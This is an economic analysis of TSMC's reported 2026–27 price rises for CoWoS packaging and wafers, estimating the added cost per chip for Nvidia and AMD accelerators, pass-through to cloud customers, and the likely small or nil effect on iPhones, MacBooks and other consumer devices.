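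Better yields could save more than the price rise costs. The dies and memory in a B200 are worth $3,800, and Epoch's estimate of about $1,000 in losses implies that roughly one package in five fails. At a yield of 98 per cent, the loss would be about $80, a saving of more than $900. That is over four times the largest increase that Epoch's packaging figure implies. But Chen's 98 per cent was for CoWoS in general, so Blackwell's yield may be lower. TSMC's contracts with Nvidia also determine which of them pays for failures.

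The breakdown also helps estimate the combined effect of TSMC's two reported increases. Before losses, Nvidia pays TSMC about $2,000 for a B200, $900 for the processor dies and $1,100 for packaging. If chip wafers rose by 10 per cent and packaging by 20 per cent, the bill would rise by $310, or 15.5 per cent. The $310 is just under 5 per cent of the full production cost. With the smallest reported increases, 3 per cent for wafers and 10 per cent for packaging, Nvidia would pay $137 more.

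These figures cover a single accelerator. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group's component costs exclude server processors, networking, cooling and buildings. They also exclude Nvidia's spending on research and software. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, so packaging is a smaller share of what a data-centre operator pays than a comparison with the bare chip suggests.

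### Other companies' AI chips

The B200 is fairly typical in this respect. Epoch AI estimated that packaging made up 15 per cent of the combined component costs of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025. Memory accounted for 63 per cent, processor dies for 13 per cent and other parts for 10 per cent. A rise of 10 to 20 per cent in packaging prices would therefore add 1.5 to 3 per cent to the average production cost. Using Epoch's widest range for packaging's share, 9 to 22 per cent, the increase would be between 0.9 and 4.4 per cent.

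Packaging's share was 19 per cent at the beginning of 2024. It then fell because the four companies' spending on HBM grew faster than their spending on CoWoS. Between 2024 and 2025, their annual HBM spending rose from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, while their CoWoS spending roughly doubled, from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion. Much of the growth in HBM spending came from putting more memory in each chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes HBM as the main constraint on chip production from 2025, after packaging had limited production in late 2024 and early 2025.

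An average is a poor guide to the effect on a particular chip. Packaging could make up a larger share of the cost of a custom AI chip with less HBM than the B200, so the price rise could affect it more. A chip with a smaller interposer would be less affected, because more interposers fit on a wafer.

### The cost across all customers

In April, TrendForce reported that investors projected TSMC would have capacity for 1.3 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, the latter averaging about 165,000 a month. At $10,000 each, 2 million wafers would cost customers $20 billion, and a rise of 10 to 20 per cent would add $2 billion to $4 billion a year.

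This total is consistent with the estimates for single chips. DIGITIMES' forecast implies 22.3 million accelerators in 2027. Dividing $20 billion among them gives about $900 each, so the rise would add $90 to $180 per accelerator, close to the table's result for Rubin. The calculation is approximate because server processors will use some of the wafers and TSMC may not fill all its lines.

The total is most sensitive to the wafer price. If every wafer cost $17,000, the bill would be $34 billion and a 10 to 20 per cent rise would add $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. An average of $17,000 is too high, because many customers use the cheaper CoWoS-S. Epoch's estimates for 2025 imply about $15,000 a wafer across the four chip designers it covers.

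TSMC's accounts offer a rough test of these prices. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) quotes the company as saying that advanced packaging was approaching 10 per cent of revenue. Packaging revenue was therefore no more than about $3.3 billion for the quarter. Epoch assumes that CoWoS brings in 70 to 85 per cent of that, or $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion. Its capacity estimates suggest that TSMC could process about 173,000 CoWoS wafers in the quarter, which implies revenue of $13,000 to $16,000 per wafer.

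The result depends on how close packaging's share of revenue was to 10 per cent. An average of $10,000 would require a share of about 6 to 7.5 per cent, which is a loose reading of "approaching". If TSMC left some capacity unused, though, it earned more from each wafer it processed. The lower price could still be accurate if it covers only the work done on the wafer and TSMC bills separately for attaching the modules to substrates.

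About $15,000 a wafer is a better estimate than $10,000 for the whole CoWoS service. At $15,000 a wafer and a yield of 98 per cent, the reported rise would add $96 to $191 to the cost of a B200 and $128 to $255 to that of a Rubin processor. Across 2 million wafers, it would cost TSMC's customers $3 billion to $6 billion a year.

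## How Nvidia, AMD and their customers would share the cost

A higher CoWoS price first affects the companies that pay TSMC for packaging, mainly Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and cloud companies that design their own chips. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller adds to its own price. If packaging costs Nvidia $200 more per chip and Nvidia raises the chip's price by $50, pass-through is 25 per cent and Nvidia bears the other $150. Pass-through depends on how much competition a seller faces and whether it can make more chips.

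### Pass-through in theory

Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to make. The most any buyer would pay is $60,000, and the price buyers will accept falls by $10 with each additional chip sold. Packaging costs then rise by $200 a chip.

If many companies sold identical chips, competition would keep the price close to $10,000. None could absorb the extra $200 in costs for long, so the price would rise to nearly $10,200. Pass-through would be close to 100 per cent because every seller faces the same increase. If only one company's costs rose, it would lose its customers by charging more.

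A single seller would charge much more even before the cost increase. Its most profitable price is $35,000, at which it sells 2,500 chips. When its cost per chip rises by $200, the most profitable price rises to $35,100 and sales fall to 2,490, so the seller passes on half the increase. It passes on half because demand is a straight line. If the most any buyer would pay is *a* and each chip costs the seller *c*, the most profitable price is (*a* + *c*)/2, which rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of cost. If demand had another shape, a single seller might pass on less than half or even more than the full increase.

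Now suppose TSMC can package only 2,000 chips. The seller can charge $40,000 for each and make a gross profit of $60 million. The $200 increase doesn't change what buyers will pay. If the seller keeps its price, its profit falls to $59.6 million and the other $400,000 goes to TSMC. If it charges $40,200 to recover the increase, it sells only 1,980 chips and makes $59.4 million. Pass-through is therefore zero, and the increase only moves profit from the seller to TSMC. The seller would keep its price at $40,000 until its cost per chip passed $20,000, when it would make more by selling fewer than 2,000 chips at a higher price.

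### Which case fits 2026 and 2027

The fixed-capacity case is the closest to the present market. The clearest evidence is in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of Nvidia's August call with investors. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, expected revenue to grow by about 70 per cent in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. She said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling, which analysts on the call took to mean 100 per cent growth, but that Nvidia couldn't get enough supply. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year.

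When an analyst asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to rank the supply constraints, he replied that the entire supply chain was struggling to keep up. It makes little difference to buyers whether packaging, memory or something else is scarcest, since any of these shortages limits how many chips Nvidia can sell. It matters more to TSMC, which competes with the memory makers for a share of Nvidia's profit.

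However, Nvidia's prices don't seem to be as high as the example predicts. A seller charging as much as buyers would pay would have no unmet demand. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to about 75 per cent by November. If demand was still high enough to double its revenue, about an eighth of that demand would go unmet at current prices.

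Nvidia has reasons to charge less than it could. Very high prices would damage its relations with large customers and give them more reason to design their own chips, as an analyst on the August call said OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. In the example, a seller that charged $38,000 each for its 2,000 chips would have buyers for 2,200, so it could add $200 to the price and still sell all 2,000. The cost increase would give the seller an explanation customers might accept, although it could have raised the price anyway.

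The theory therefore does not predict how much of a cost increase Nvidia would pass on in 2027. Nvidia can absorb a small increase or pass it on to buyers, who have few alternatives. If supply catches up with demand in 2028, Nvidia will again have to weigh passing on a cost rise against losing sales.

### What Nvidia has said about costs and prices

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, just over twice that of a year earlier, and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent. For the next quarter, it expects revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

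The expected fall in the margin comes mainly from memory. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Nvidia still thought it could keep its gross margin in the mid-70s while input costs rose. By August, Kress was telling investors that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that the margin would fall to a low of 71 to 72 per cent in the quarter to January, then rise to 72 to 73 per cent in fiscal 2028, once price increases Nvidia had already made took effect in February. She didn't mention packaging in this explanation. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) also reported that Nvidia had been absorbing cost increases before it lowered its forecast.

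These forecasts give a rough idea of how much of the memory cost increase Nvidia means to recover. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, $100 of revenue includes $25 of costs and $75 of gross profit. If the margin falls to 71.5 per cent with prices unchanged, those costs have risen to $28.50. To raise the margin to 72.5 per cent, Nvidia would have to charge $103.60 for the same products. Its gross profit would then be $75.10, so the price increases would recover the whole $3.50 of added cost. If memory costs rise further, as Kress expects, Nvidia would have to recover more than the added cost to reach a margin of 72.5 per cent.

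The calculation assumes that Nvidia keeps selling the same products, but it is moving from Blackwell to Rubin, and the forecast ranges are wide enough that Nvidia may not recover all of its added costs. Even so, Nvidia is clearly willing to change its prices during the shortage, so it could pass on a packaging price increase too.

Nvidia's supply agreements could delay that increase. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and Kress said in November that the agreements ran to the end of the decade. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* calculated that growth of 70 per cent would bring fiscal 2028 revenue close to $700 billion. At a gross margin of 72.5 per cent, the goods sold that year would cost Nvidia about $190 billion, so the commitments equal about two years of such costs. The agreements' terms are private, but if they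 fix CoWoS prices, the rise will affect only later or additional orders.

### The effect on Nvidia's gross margin

Nvidia should spend about $15 billion on CoWoS in 2027 if it takes half of the 2 million wafers that investors expect and pays $15,000 for each. A price rise of 10 to 20 per cent would add $1.5 billion to $3 billion. If Nvidia did not raise its own prices, its gross margin would fall by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on revenue of $700 billion.

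An estimate for a single chip is similar. If Nvidia kept the price of a B200 at $35,000, the added cost of $96 to $191 would lower its gross margin on the chip by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points (the added cost divided by the price). This is slightly more than the estimate for the whole company, because Nvidia also earns revenue from networking equipment and other products that need less CoWoS packaging or none.

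The forecast fall in gross margin from 75 to 71.5 per cent, which Kress attributed to memory, is eight to sixteen times as large as the effect of packaging on the company-wide margin. Nvidia's ordinary forecasting errors are also larger than the packaging effect. In August it forecast a gross margin of 74 per cent for the October quarter, plus or minus half a point, and the result was 74.8 per cent.

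### Why AMD may be more exposed

AMD is much smaller than Nvidia and keeps less of each dollar of revenue. 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts AMD's third-quarter gross margin at 54 per cent under American accounting rules (GAAP). The adjusted margin, which leaves out items such as the cost of past acquisitions, was 56 per cent, and AMD expects about 55 per cent in the fourth quarter.

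| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| GAAP gross margin | 74.8 per cent | 54 per cent |
| GAAP operating profit as a share of revenue | 67 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | About $130 billion | About $17 billion |
| Gross margin forecast for the next quarter | 71 to 72 per cent | About 55 per cent, adjusted |
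| Fall in operating profit if costs rise by 1 per cent of revenue | 1.5 per cent | 4.7 per cent |

If packaging added $200 to the cost of an Nvidia or AMD accelerator and neither company raised its price, Nvidia's gross margin on a $35,000 chip would fall by 0.6 percentage points. AMD doesn't publish its prices, but if it charged $20,000, its margin would fall by one point. With gross margins of 72.5 per cent for Nvidia and 55 per cent for AMD, Nvidia would lose 0.8 per cent of its gross profit on the chip and AMD 1.8 per cent. Much of this difference comes from the assumed prices. If AMD also charged $35,000, both margins would fall by 0.6 points, though AMD would still lose a larger share of its gross profit.

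The effect on AMD's overall margin depends on how much CoWoS it buys. If it bought a tenth of the 2 million wafers at $15,000 each, it would pay $3 billion, and the price rise would add $300 million to $600 million. AMD's fourth-quarter forecast implies revenue of $68 billion a year, so its gross margin would fall by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, about twice as much as Nvidia's. If AMD bought only a twentieth of the wafers, the two companies' margins would fall by about the same amount. If AMD's revenue grows in 2027, its margin would fall by less in both cases.

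AMD's exposure to the price rise is growing as it sells more AI accelerators. Data-centre products made up 64 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 47 per cent a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Much of that data-centre revenue came from EPYC server processors, many of which don't yet need CoWoS or a similar package. AMD's new Instinct MI450 accelerators do need this kind of packaging, as will some future server processors.

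TSMC's separate increase in wafer prices affects more of AMD's business. *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) reported in June that the increase would cover processes that account for 74 per cent of TSMC's wafer business. AMD would pay more for laptop and desktop processors as well as data-centre chips, and it has less room to raise its laptop and desktop prices. Revenue in its client and gaming division fell by 8 per cent over the year, and operating profit fell by 34 per cent.

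AMD is the smaller supplier of accelerators, so it would have trouble raising its prices if Nvidia held its own steady. Nvidia's price increase in February 2027 will make it easier for AMD to recover its costs, at least while customers can't get all the accelerators they want.

### Broadcom and custom AI chips

TSMC's other large customers include Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Broadcom helps companies such as Google turn their own designs into chips that TSMC can make. It usually pays for manufacturing and packaging, then sells the finished chips to the company that commissioned them.

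The contract between Broadcom and its customer therefore determines who pays first. If the price per chip is fixed, Broadcom would bear a $200 increase until the next negotiation. If the customer pays the cost of production plus a fixed fee, the customer would bear the whole $200. If the contract sets Broadcom's profit as a percentage of the price, the customer would pay even more, because Broadcom would have to add $400 to keep a gross margin of 50 per cent. Broadcom and its customers don't publish these terms.

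An increase in packaging costs is usually a larger share of the price of a custom chip than of an Nvidia chip, because the custom chip has a smaller markup over its production cost. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the CoWoS rise would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to the average production cost of an AI chip. If Broadcom charged twice the production cost and passed on only the added dollars, its customer would pay 0.8 to 1.5 per cent more. If Nvidia also passed on only the added dollars, the buyer of a $35,000 B200 would pay 0.3 to 0.5 per cent more.

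Some cloud companies, such as Amazon, do more of the design themselves and deal with TSMC directly. They have no separate chip seller to share the increase with, so they add the full amount to their spending on data centres. They also avoid paying Nvidia's margin, which is worth thousands of dollars a chip. An extra $200 for packaging would hardly affect their choice between a custom chip and one from Nvidia, which would also cost more to package. The number of packages TSMC will promise them is likely to matter more, particularly since Nvidia has reserved over half of the capacity.

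### The price of rented computing

Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, so they can spread a higher purchase price over several years. The reported rise would add up to about $255 to the cost of a Rubin processor. If Nvidia passed on exactly that amount, and a cloud company rented the processor out for 80 per cent of the hours in five years, the company would need to charge another 0.7 cents an hour to recover it. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a rental price of, say, $4 an hour.

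Nvidia might instead raise its price enough to keep its gross margin at 72.5 per cent. At that margin, each dollar of added cost requires $3.64 of added revenue, so Nvidia would have to charge about $930 more. To recover that, the cloud company would need another 2.6 cents an hour, or about 0.7 per cent of the same rent, before interest.

Huang told investors in August that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia if the operator buys Vera Rubin systems. If Nvidia added the $1.5 billion to $3 billion to its prices in proportion to revenue, the operator would pay $86 million to $171 million more per gigawatt, or 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the $60 billion.

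The cost would also be small for the largest cloud companies. Kress cited a forecast that the five biggest would spend $1.3 trillion on equipment and buildings in 2027. Even if they paid the entire $3 billion to $6 billion that the rise would cost TSMC's customers, their spending would rise by less than 0.5 per cent.

In the short run, cloud rents probably wouldn't respond to the rise. Kress said in August that every cloud Nvidia serves was using all its Nvidia computing capacity. As with the chips themselves, a cloud company with no spare capacity can charge what its customers will pay, whatever it spent on the hardware. Customers with long contracts are protected until those contracts end. Over several years, higher costs could make cloud companies build less, which would push rents up. If they passed on only the added dollars, rents would rise by no more than a small fraction of 1 per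 cent.

The number of chips TSMC can package is more likely to affect rents for computing. If a 1 per cent increase in the supply of computing lowered rents by 1 per cent, that would more than offset the rise in most of these estimates. Customers would therefore gain from a higher CoWoS price if it led TSMC to add even a little extra capacity.

### Lower margins or higher prices

许 wrote that the rise would either reduce Nvidia's gross margin or make its customers pay more. Both could easily happen at once, so a lower margin would be poor evidence that Nvidia had shielded its customers from the increase. If packaging costs rose by $191 on a $35,000 chip with a gross margin of 72.5 per cent, and Nvidia absorbed the whole increase, the margin would fall to 72.0 per cent. If Nvidia instead raised the price by $191, its profit on the chip wouldn't change, but the margin would still fall to 72.1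 per cent.

The CoWoS price rise may not reduce Nvidia's margin or raise its prices. Huang expected yields to improve during 2027, which could offset the added cost. Nvidia may also negotiate a smaller increase than TSMC's other customers.

Nvidia will most likely pay the increase itself at first, unless it already allowed for one when it set its 2027 prices. It had raised those prices by August, two months before the CoWoS report, but it could have known TSMC's plans from private negotiations. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported in November that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Cloud companies will therefore probably pay more for Nvidia's chips in 2027 whatever happens to CoWoS prices, and memory will account for much more of that increase than packaging.

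Nvidia's accounts are unlikely to show how the company and its customers shared the cost. Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory in July, about four months' worth at the rate it was selling goods. If TSMC raised the price of CoWoS in January 2027, most of the added cost would reach Nvidia's reported margin from about May, three months after Nvidia's own price increases took effect.

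## Whether the packaging rise reaches iPhones, other phones and laptops

News coverage linked the price rise to phones and laptops within a day of the first reports. *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* (2026), published by the Indian newspaper Business Standard on 28 October, argues that AI processors need HBM and CoWoS packaging, and that demand for both exceeds supply. TSMC can't add packaging lines quickly, so it may raise its packaging price by up to 20 per cent. It may also charge more for wafers. Because memory has already made phones and laptops more expensive, the newspaper concluded that higher chip costs could put more pressure on device makers.

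Business Standard said the proposed rise mainly concerns AI processors. Its argument can hold even if no phone contains a CoWoS package, as long as the shortage spreads to suppliers that phone makers also use. 許's claim that iPhones and MacBooks could become more expensive is more direct, because it requires Apple itself to buy the affected packaging. 許 also named Qualcomm and MediaTek among TSMC's main customers, but a company can buy TSMC's wafers without buying CoWoS.

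Business Standard reports a rise of up to 25 per cent in some of TSMC's charges. According to *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026), that figure combines the largest basic wafer price rise, 10 per cent, with the largest premium on extra capacity for high-performance computing, 15 per cent. The premium wouldn't apply to phone processors, but it might apply to laptop processors, because TSMC counts PC chips as high-performance computing in its financial reports.

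### The packaging in iPhones

For years Apple's phone processors used TSMC's InFO (Integrated Fan-Out) packaging. TSMC sets the processor die in moulding compound, then builds thin layers of copper wiring across the die and the surrounding compound. The wiring spreads the die's connections over a wider area, so the package needs neither a silicon interposer nor a separate substrate. In the phone version, InFO-PoP ("package on package"), the DRAM sits on top of the processor. TSMC described InFO-PoP in its 2019 annual report as packaging for mobile application processors. TechSpot reported that Apple used it in iPhones until the iPhone 18 Pro.

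In September, Apple (2026) announced a new package for the A20 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro. The package places the processor die beside the memory, which lets the processor touch the phone's cooling chamber directly. Apple didn't name the method, but TechSpot identified it as WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module), which joins the processor and memory through a shared layer of copper wiring. WMCM is similar in principle to CoWoS-R, but the package is far smaller and holds ordinary phone DRAM instead of HBM.

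TSMC also makes WMCM packages on different lines from CoWoS. *TSMC Reportedly Expands WMCM Packaging for Apple* (TrendForce, January 2026) cites a Commercial Times report that TSMC was upgrading InFO equipment at its Longtan plant for WMCM and building a new line in Chiayi. Investors expected capacity of about 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and more than 120,000 in 2027. If each phone package covers 300 square millimetres, about 190 fit on a wafer, so 120,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 270 million phones a year, which is more than Apple normally sells.

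### Macs and Apple's planned server chip

The M5-generation MacBook Air and cheapest MacBook Pro use a conventional single-die processor, according to MacSales' *Inside the M5 Pro and M5 Max*. It has no second processor die to connect, so it needs no CoWoS interposer. Apple has since introduced the M6, its first 2-nanometre chip. Commercial Times expected Apple's 2-nanometre Mac chips to increase demand for WMCM, but no published teardown confirms how Apple packages the M6.

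More expensive MacBook Pros use packaging closer to CoWoS. Apple (2026) announced in March that the M5 Pro and M5 Max each connect two dies with advanced packaging. Sohail initially reported in *M5 Pro & M5 Max Feature Vertically Stacked Dies* that one die sat on top of the other, but Apple later told the site that they sit side by side.

Two companies have since taken the M5 Pro apart. *Apple M5 Pro Package Analysis*, by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, found separate processor and graphics dies on a silicon interposer and compared the layout to CoWoS-S. However, CoWoS-S connects parts with tiny solder bumps, while the M5 Pro uses hybrid bonding, in which polished copper pads on the two surfaces join directly. TechInsights identified the method as a version of TSMC's SoIC (System on Integrated Chips). Counterpoint Research's *Apple M5 Pro Chip Teardown Analysis* (2026) suggests a different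 version, SoIC-mH. Both teardowns place the chip in the SoIC family, which TSMC sells as a separate service from CoWoS.

Apple's largest Mac processors use another method. The M3 Ultra in the Mac Studio desktop joins two M3 Max dies with InFO-LSI, according to TechInsights' *Apple M3 ULTRA SoC Advanced Packaging Analysis* (2025). InFO-LSI is a form of InFO that uses a small piece of silicon to carry the densest wiring.

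Of Apple's products, its planned AI server chip, known internally as Baltra, is the most likely to need CoWoS. TrendForce's *Apple Reportedly Sources Glass Substrate Samples Directly* (2026) reports that Apple is developing the chip with Broadcom and expects to use one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes. Saleem's *Apple To Use M5 Pro & M5 Max Architecture* reports that Morgan Stanley found Apple was reserving more SoIC capacity ahead of Baltra's launch. But Wccftech's *Apple’s Server Chip To Use Intel EMIB Packaging Amid Choked TSMC CoWoS* cites a forecast by the brokerage GF Securities that custom chips from Apple and Broadcom will use Intel's EMIB in 2028. Both could be right, since a manufacturer can join dies with SoIC and then put them in a different, larger package. A first version of Baltra in 2027 could therefore still need CoWoS.

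Even then, Baltra would go into Apple's data centres, not iPhones, and run AI services for Apple's devices. If Apple bought a million Baltra chips in a year and CoWoS added $200 to each, Apple would pay an extra $200 million. Spread over about 250 million iPhones, that is 80 cents a phone.

### Other phones and laptops

Qualcomm and MediaTek supply the processors for most expensive Android phones. These processors normally have their memory on top too, but packaging contractors assemble many of them on thin resin substrates. The processors don't use HBM, so they don't need CoWoS.

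Intel assembles its own laptop processors, mostly with its Foveros method, even when TSMC makes some of the dies. Most of AMD's laptop processors are single dies on a resin substrate. TechInsights notes that AMD's X3D gaming processors use SoIC to stack extra memory on the processor. Nvidia's graphics chips for gaming laptops use separate memory chips on the circuit board, so they don't need CoWoS either.

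One possible exception is Nvidia's GB10, a processor for small desktop AI computers. It joins two dies in what Nvidia calls a 2.5D package, a category that includes CoWoS and several other methods.

| Product | Packaging | Would a rise in CoWoS prices alone affect it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro | InFO-PoP | No |
| iPhone 18 Pro | WMCM | No |
| MacBook Air with M5 | Conventional, single processor die | No |
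| MacBook Pro with M5 Pro or M5 Max | SoIC | No |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | InFO-LSI | No |
| Apple's planned server chip | Undisclosed; reports mention SoIC and EMIB | Possibly |
| Phones with Qualcomm or MediaTek processors | Usually package on package | No |
| Most Windows laptops | Conventional packages or Intel's own methods | No |
| Nvidia and AMD data-centre accelerators | CoWoS | Yes |

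The direct route to phones and mainstream laptops is therefore closed, at least if the rise applies only to CoWoS.

### If TSMC raised the price of all its advanced packaging

In 许's article, the 10 to 20 per cent increase applies to TSMC's advanced packaging, with CoWoS as the main product concerned, so the rise could also cover other packaging products. If TSMC raised the prices of InFO, WMCM and SoIC as well, Apple would pay more.

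SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC earned at least $3.5 billion from Apple's InFO packaging in 2025, compared with $8.4 billion from CoWoS. Together they come to $11.9 billion, or just under 10 per cent of TSMC's $122 billion revenue. This fits what TSMC told investors in January, which was that advanced packaging had brought in slightly more than 10 per cent of its 2025 revenue, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

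If all $3.5 billion went on 250 million iPhones, packaging would cost $14 a phone, and a rise of 10 to 20 per cent would add $1.40 to $2.80. The cost of InFO per phone is probably lower, because some of the money pays for chips in other Apple devices. But WMCM may cost more than InFO. If it cost twice as much, the same percentage rise would add $2.80 to $5.60, which is less than half a per cent of the iPhone 18 Pro's starting price of $1,199.

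The rise would affect a MacBook Pro more, because its package is larger. If Apple paid $15,000 for a wafer of M5 Pro packages, the same as the estimate for CoWoS, and each interposer covered 500 square millimetres, about 105 would fit on a wafer at $143 each. The rise would then add $14 to $29, or 0.7 to 1.3 per cent of the price of a $2,200 laptop. This is only a rough estimate, because Apple and TSMC publish neither the wafer price nor the interposer size.

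A wider price rise seems less likely than one limited to CoWoS. The reports attribute the increase to a shortage of CoWoS capacity, and none describes a similar shortage of WMCM. Apple also buys most of TSMC's phone packaging, which gives it a strong position in price negotiations.

### Shared equipment and materials

CoWoS and phone packaging compete for machines that place dies, apply moulding compound and grind wafers thin. A long wait for these machines could delay new WMCM lines, though TSMC can reuse much of its InFO equipment at Longtan. There is little sign that the machines have become more expensive, since their makers said in October that TSMC was ordering at existing prices.

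Factory space may matter more in the long run. TSMC can't use the same floor space for both WMCM and CoWoS, and customers are queuing for CoWoS. TSMC could charge Apple more for WMCM on the grounds that it could otherwise earn more from AI chips in that space. But Apple has presumably negotiated most of its capacity in advance, so this would affect future lines more than existing ones.

Phone chips and AI chips also share materials. Many substrates contain fine glass cloth to stop them warping, and only a few companies make the grades that barely expand when heated. An AI accelerator needs a much larger substrate than a phone chip, with many more layers, so growth in AI orders can quickly use up the supply of cloth. The cloth in a phone's substrates costs very little, so a shortage would hurt a phone maker more than a higher price.

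### Ordinary packaging and older processes

Besides its processor, a phone contains dozens of chips that control the battery, drive the screen, amplify sound and handle radio signals. Packaging contractors assemble most of them, so STATS ChipPAC's price rises could reach phones and laptops that contain no TSMC packaging. DIGITIMES reports that the increases vary, so they don't provide a single rate for ordinary chips.

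Many of these smaller chips come from older manufacturing processes, where prices are also rising. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, reported in June that AI demand had spread to power-management chips and many other supporting parts, tightening capacity on both the older 8-inch wafers and the 12-inch wafers that newer processes use. An AI server draws far more power than an ordinary one and needs many more chips to regulate it, so data centres and phone makers are now competing for the same production.

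The cost to a phone maker depends on how much of a chip's price comes from its wafer and its packaging. Suppose a phone contains $40 of these smaller chips, whose designers spend $16 on wafers and $8 on packaging and testing. If wafers rose by 10 per cent and packaging by 20 per cent, each increase would add $1.60, and the designers would have to charge $3.20 more in total to keep the same profit per chip. A cheap phone with half as many of these chips would cost $1.60 more to make. That is about 1.1 per cent of a $150 price, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a $3.20 increase on a $1,199 phone.

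A shortage could do more damage than these price rises, because a phone maker can't ship a phone without its power-management chip, even if the chip costs only 50 cents. Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, reported in July that some chip designers couldn't fill orders because they couldn't get enough production.

Most of these increases would have happened without the CoWoS rise. They result from the same growth in AI spending as that rise, and several came before the October report. If TSMC left its CoWoS price unchanged, STATS ChipPAC's lines would still be full, so it would still have a reason to charge more.

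CoWoS does affect older processes in one direct way, because TSMC uses them to make interposers. TrendForce also reported in its January article that TSMC might expand 40- and 65-nanometre production at its Fab 14 in southern Taiwan to make interposers and silicon bridges. Each CoWoS-S wafer needs a full interposer wafer. TSMC is aiming for 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. If a quarter of them were CoWoS-S, they would need 50,000 interposer wafers a month, as much as a sizeable factory produces. Any capacity TSMC took from existing lines to make these would leave less for ordinary chips. But the amount would depend on how many interposers TSMC needs, and a higher CoWoS price would, if anything, reduce that number.

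### How wafer prices affect a phone processor

TSMC's wafer prices can affect consumers more directly than its CoWoS prices, because every processor TSMC makes for a phone or laptop is cut from a wafer. In *iPhone price hike looms as TSMC increases chip costs*, Chawake (2026) argued in July that the reported rise for 2027 could make iPhones more expensive. The formula for the cost added to a CoWoS package can also be used to calculate the cost added to a processor.

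Estimates are available for most of the A20 Pro inputs. Sohail, in *Apple To Shift From InFO To Wafer-Level Multi-Chip Module Packaging*, gives an estimated price of $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer. Before the launch, Notebookcheck relayed a leak suggesting that the die would be about the same size as its predecessor's, at roughly 98.6 square millimetres. A wafer with a 3-millimetre unusable edge holds about 620 dies of that size.

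The yield is harder to estimate. TSMC reported excellent progress on 2-nanometre yields in its 2025 annual report but gave no percentage. The table therefore uses three yields, along with the lowest and highest price rises reported for 2027.

| Yield | Good processors per wafer | Wafer cost per processor | Added by a 3 per cent rise | Added by a 10 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 434 | $69 | $2.07 | $6.91 |
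| 80 per cent | 496 | $60 | $1.81 | $6.05 |
| 90 per cent | 558 | $54 | $1.61 | $5.38 |

A rise in wafer prices would therefore add about $2 to $7 to the cost of an iPhone processor. A general rise in packaging prices would probably add less, and a rise in CoWoS prices alone would add nothing. The effect of higher wafer prices on a mid-sized laptop processor is similar. A 150-square-millimetre die from a $20,000 3-nanometre wafer costs about $63 at a yield of 80 per cent, so a 10 per cent rise in the wafer price would add about $6.

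These costs are far below a figure that circulated widely before the launch. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Notifies Clients of 8–10% Sub-5nm Hike in 2026* (2025) relayed press reports that 2-nanometre phone chips could cost around $280 each, and iClarified's *Apple's 2nm A20 Chip for iPhone 18 Pro to Cost $280* (2026) repeated the figure in January, describing it as an 80 per cent increase. The wafer alone would cost $280 per chip only if about 107 of its 620 dies worked, a yield of 17 per cent, which is too low for Apple to sell a phone in large numbers.

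The $280 might include packaging, testing and memory, but it still looks too high. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Costing Apple 38% More to Make, TrendForce Estimates* (2026) reports that the processor's share of the total cost of the phone's parts should fall below 10 per cent by the first half of 2027 as memory takes up more of it. A $280 processor would then mean the parts cost more than $2,800, in a phone that starts at $1,199. If the processor costs $74 to $88, with $60 for the wafer and $14 to $28 for packaging, the parts would cost at least $740 to $880, which is much more plausible.

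Under the same forecast, the wafer price rise would have a limited effect on the cost of parts. If the processor makes up less than a tenth of the cost of parts, a 10 per cent increase in the processor's cost adds less than 1 per cent to the total.

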